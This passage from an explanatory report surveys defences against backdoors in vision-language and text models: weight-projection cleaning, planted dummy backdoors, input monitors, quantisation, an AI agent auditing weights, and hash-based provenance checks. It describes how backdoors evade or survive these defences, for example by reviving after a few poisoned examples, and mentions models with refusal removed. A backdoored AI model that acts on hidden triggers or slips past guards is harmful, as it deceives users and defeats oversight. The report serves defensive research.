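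Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about OrthoPurify and trained the backdoor to stay close to the normal directions. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees removed every backdoor that still worked. When the attacker forced the directions even closer together, the backdoor failed without any defence. The test covered only one patch trigger on one model. The defender also lowered the threshold after the attacker had acted, so an attacker who anticipates the lower threshold could adapt again.

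In the main tests, the backdoor made the model output a fixed sentence, either in place of the normal answer or inserted into it. A backdoor that targets refusal might be harder to separate from normal training, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal. OrthoPurify also needs the public starting point $W_0$ to be clean, because subtracting a $W_0$ that already contains the backdoor removes the backdoor from the comparison.

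*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison with a trusted base model to correct LoRA adapters, which are small files of added weights that people share online. The researchers tested it against five attacks on three text models, and each correction took less than 20 seconds to build. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also edits the weights of text models, but it assumes the developer already knows the trigger.

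### Planting backdoors to find one

Li and Kim's method, another of the three approaches that Antipov reported, needs neither the trigger nor a clean earlier version of the model. The developer makes several copies of the suspect text model and plants a different backdoor in each. Each copy has a twin trained on the same clean data without the poison. Subtracting the twin's weights from the copy's leaves mainly the changes that the new backdoor caused. Li and Kim call the components that change in every pair a backdoor signature. The developer then disables or resets those components in the suspect model and briefly retrains it to restore fluent writing.

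This works only if the unknown backdoor uses the same components as the planted ones. Li and Kim tested several behaviours, including slanted opinions, unwanted refusals and malicious code, but not compliance with harmful requests. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies a related idea to backdoors against refusal in text models. Its premise is that different triggers must eventually bypass the same safety mechanisms, so a backdoor the developer controls can interfere with an unknown one.

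Planting another backdoor carries some risk. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes cases where a second backdoor erases the first from cases where the first survives, or where its trigger starts to set off the second one's behaviour. Developers who use this approach should therefore choose a harmless behaviour for the planted backdoor.

### Suppressed or erased?

The remaining method in Antipov's report removes suspicious directions from LoRA adapters without retraining them. It reduced the ASR from almost 100% to less than 10%. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested this method and several others on text models by trying to restore the backdoor with only five poisoned examples.

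After one pass through those examples, the attack success rate was between 92% and 100% for most of the cleaned models, but still 0% for a model that had never contained the backdoor. The cleaning had therefore stopped the trigger from working but left enough of the backdoor in the weights for the models to relearn it easily. NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch also failed this test. Fu and Gao don't list OrthoPurify among the methods that failed, but it uses the same kind of projection and left up to 17% of the measured signal along the suspicious directions.

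The practical danger is smaller than it appears from these figures. After a second pass, the model that had never contained the backdoor also reached 100%. An attacker who can train the cleaned model on five chosen examples can therefore plant a new backdoor almost as easily as revive the old one. What remains of the old backdoor would matter more if ordinary fine-tuning could revive it, which this experiment doesn't test.

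The simplest projection removes a single direction from each part of the adapter. Fu and Gao found that it can fail when the backdoor is spread over many directions, as it was in one of the model families they tested. Their own method removes more directions and adds some from a harmless adapter. It kept the ASR at 0% after one pass and about 43% after two.

### Watching inputs in use

If a backdoor remains in the model, the developer can still try to stop it from activating. Some defences alter each picture before the model processes it, and others look for unusual internal signals during processing. Altering the picture can weaken fragile triggers, such as frequency patterns, but a particular photo or a physical object would probably still work as a trigger.

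Jiang, Liang and colleagues' *PurMM* uses a VLM's attention to find and neutralise triggers as inputs arrive. Yang and colleagues compared it with another such defence, CleanSight, and with OrthoPurify. All three reduced the ASR of a patch backdoor to 0%. When the backdoor inserted a phrase into an otherwise normal caption, the ASR was 50.0% with PurMM, 11.7% with CleanSight and 0% with OrthoPurify. Checking every input also adds computation, so OrthoPurify used less in total than PurMM after 16 inputs and less than CleanSight after 68.

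When a backdoor stops a model from refusing requests, checking the model's replies with a guard model or a fixed rule may be more useful than looking for the trigger, provided the attacker hasn't also tampered with the guard.

### Quantisation is an unreliable defence

In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents backdoored guard models by editing their weights, with attack success rates of 93% to 100%. The researchers then tested whether quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, would remove the backdoors. Quantisation rounds the weights, which might destroy a small, precise change while leaving the rest of the model usable.

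In one altered version of the guard ShieldGemma 2, the trigger still worked every time after quantisation to 4 or 8 bits. In QwenGuard, 8-bit quantisation stopped the backdoor but made almost every ordinary reply unreadable. Unaltered models kept working at the same precision, so the edits had made these models fragile. A backdoored PaliGemma VLM for reading documents still gave the attacker's answer 96% of the time at 4 bits.

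Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that quantisation either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model. However, in one of their tests, 4-bit quantisation disabled the backdoor in a version of QwenGuard, and 98% of its ratings of clean inputs still matched those of the unaltered guard. Quantising the same version to 8 bits ruined it, and a developer without the trigger couldn't tell which outcome had occurred. Each test used only 50 samples.

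Quantisation can also activate a backdoor. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes attacks on image classifiers that stay dormant until someone quantises or prunes the model. Developers should therefore test the compressed version they plan to release, as well as the original.

### An AI agent that audits weights

Dabholkar and colleagues also asked an AI agent to decide whether a model's weights had been altered. The agent could read the weights but couldn't run the model, and it had no clean copy for comparison. It correctly classified every backdoored and clean model. In the altered models, it found isolated irregularities in a few layers and weights that pushed directly towards particular output words.

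Detection succeeded on all seven backdoored models that the experiments produced. This is encouraging, but a detector with a true success rate of only 65% would get the same result about 5% of the time. All seven models were also made with the same editing method, in which small changes stand out against otherwise smooth weights.

Backdoors learned in training probably look different from implanted ones. According to Pogorelec, ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanting neurons makes large changes to a few groups of weights. A backdoor learned through fine-tuning can be hard to distinguish from the broad changes around it. Yang and colleagues found that the directions in backdoored and clean updates were almost identical in size, and that only a few differed in orientation. They needed the original weights to see this. Li and Kim found that a backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat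 still worked after they removed the poisoned changes from up to 11 consecutive blocks of one type, so it had no single location for an auditor to find.

The audit also checked whether someone had edited the weights, which is different from checking for a backdoor. People edit weights for legitimate reasons, such as improving a model's mathematics. A harder test would mix backdoors learned in training with harmless edits and ordinary fine-tuned models. An attacker who knew about the audit could also try to make the edits harder to detect.

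### What provenance checks can establish

Microsoft's researchers believe that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights, and Pogorelec quotes one of them as saying no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after every update.

The simplest comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash of a downloaded vision encoder matches the one its developer published, the download is almost certainly the developer's original file. This check would expose a tampered copy like the one in the BadVision experiment, but not a backdoor that was already present when the developer calculated the hash. Whoever downloads the encoder must also get the published hash from a trustworthy source,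 since an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash.

Hashes can similarly reveal changes to training data. If a dataset lists images by web address, a hash recorded for each image can show that the picture was later replaced, for example by someone who bought the domain. It can't show that the original picture and caption were harmless. Records of who supplied each example help a developer remove everything from a source that later proves malicious, but this doesn't undo what a model has already learned from those examples.

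Checking that a model's weights match the original also leaves the accompanying code unchecked. The architectural backdoor that Briglia and colleagues built works without changing any of the original weights, so a developer has to verify the code files separately. The comparison doesn't work on quantised models, because their weights no longer match the original exactly. A developer can instead check the full-precision file and then quantise it in-house.

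Provenance checks help least with models that are supposed to differ from their base. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusal direction. Comparing one of these with its base will show that the weights changed, which the publisher has already disclosed, but it won't prove that removing refusal was the only change.
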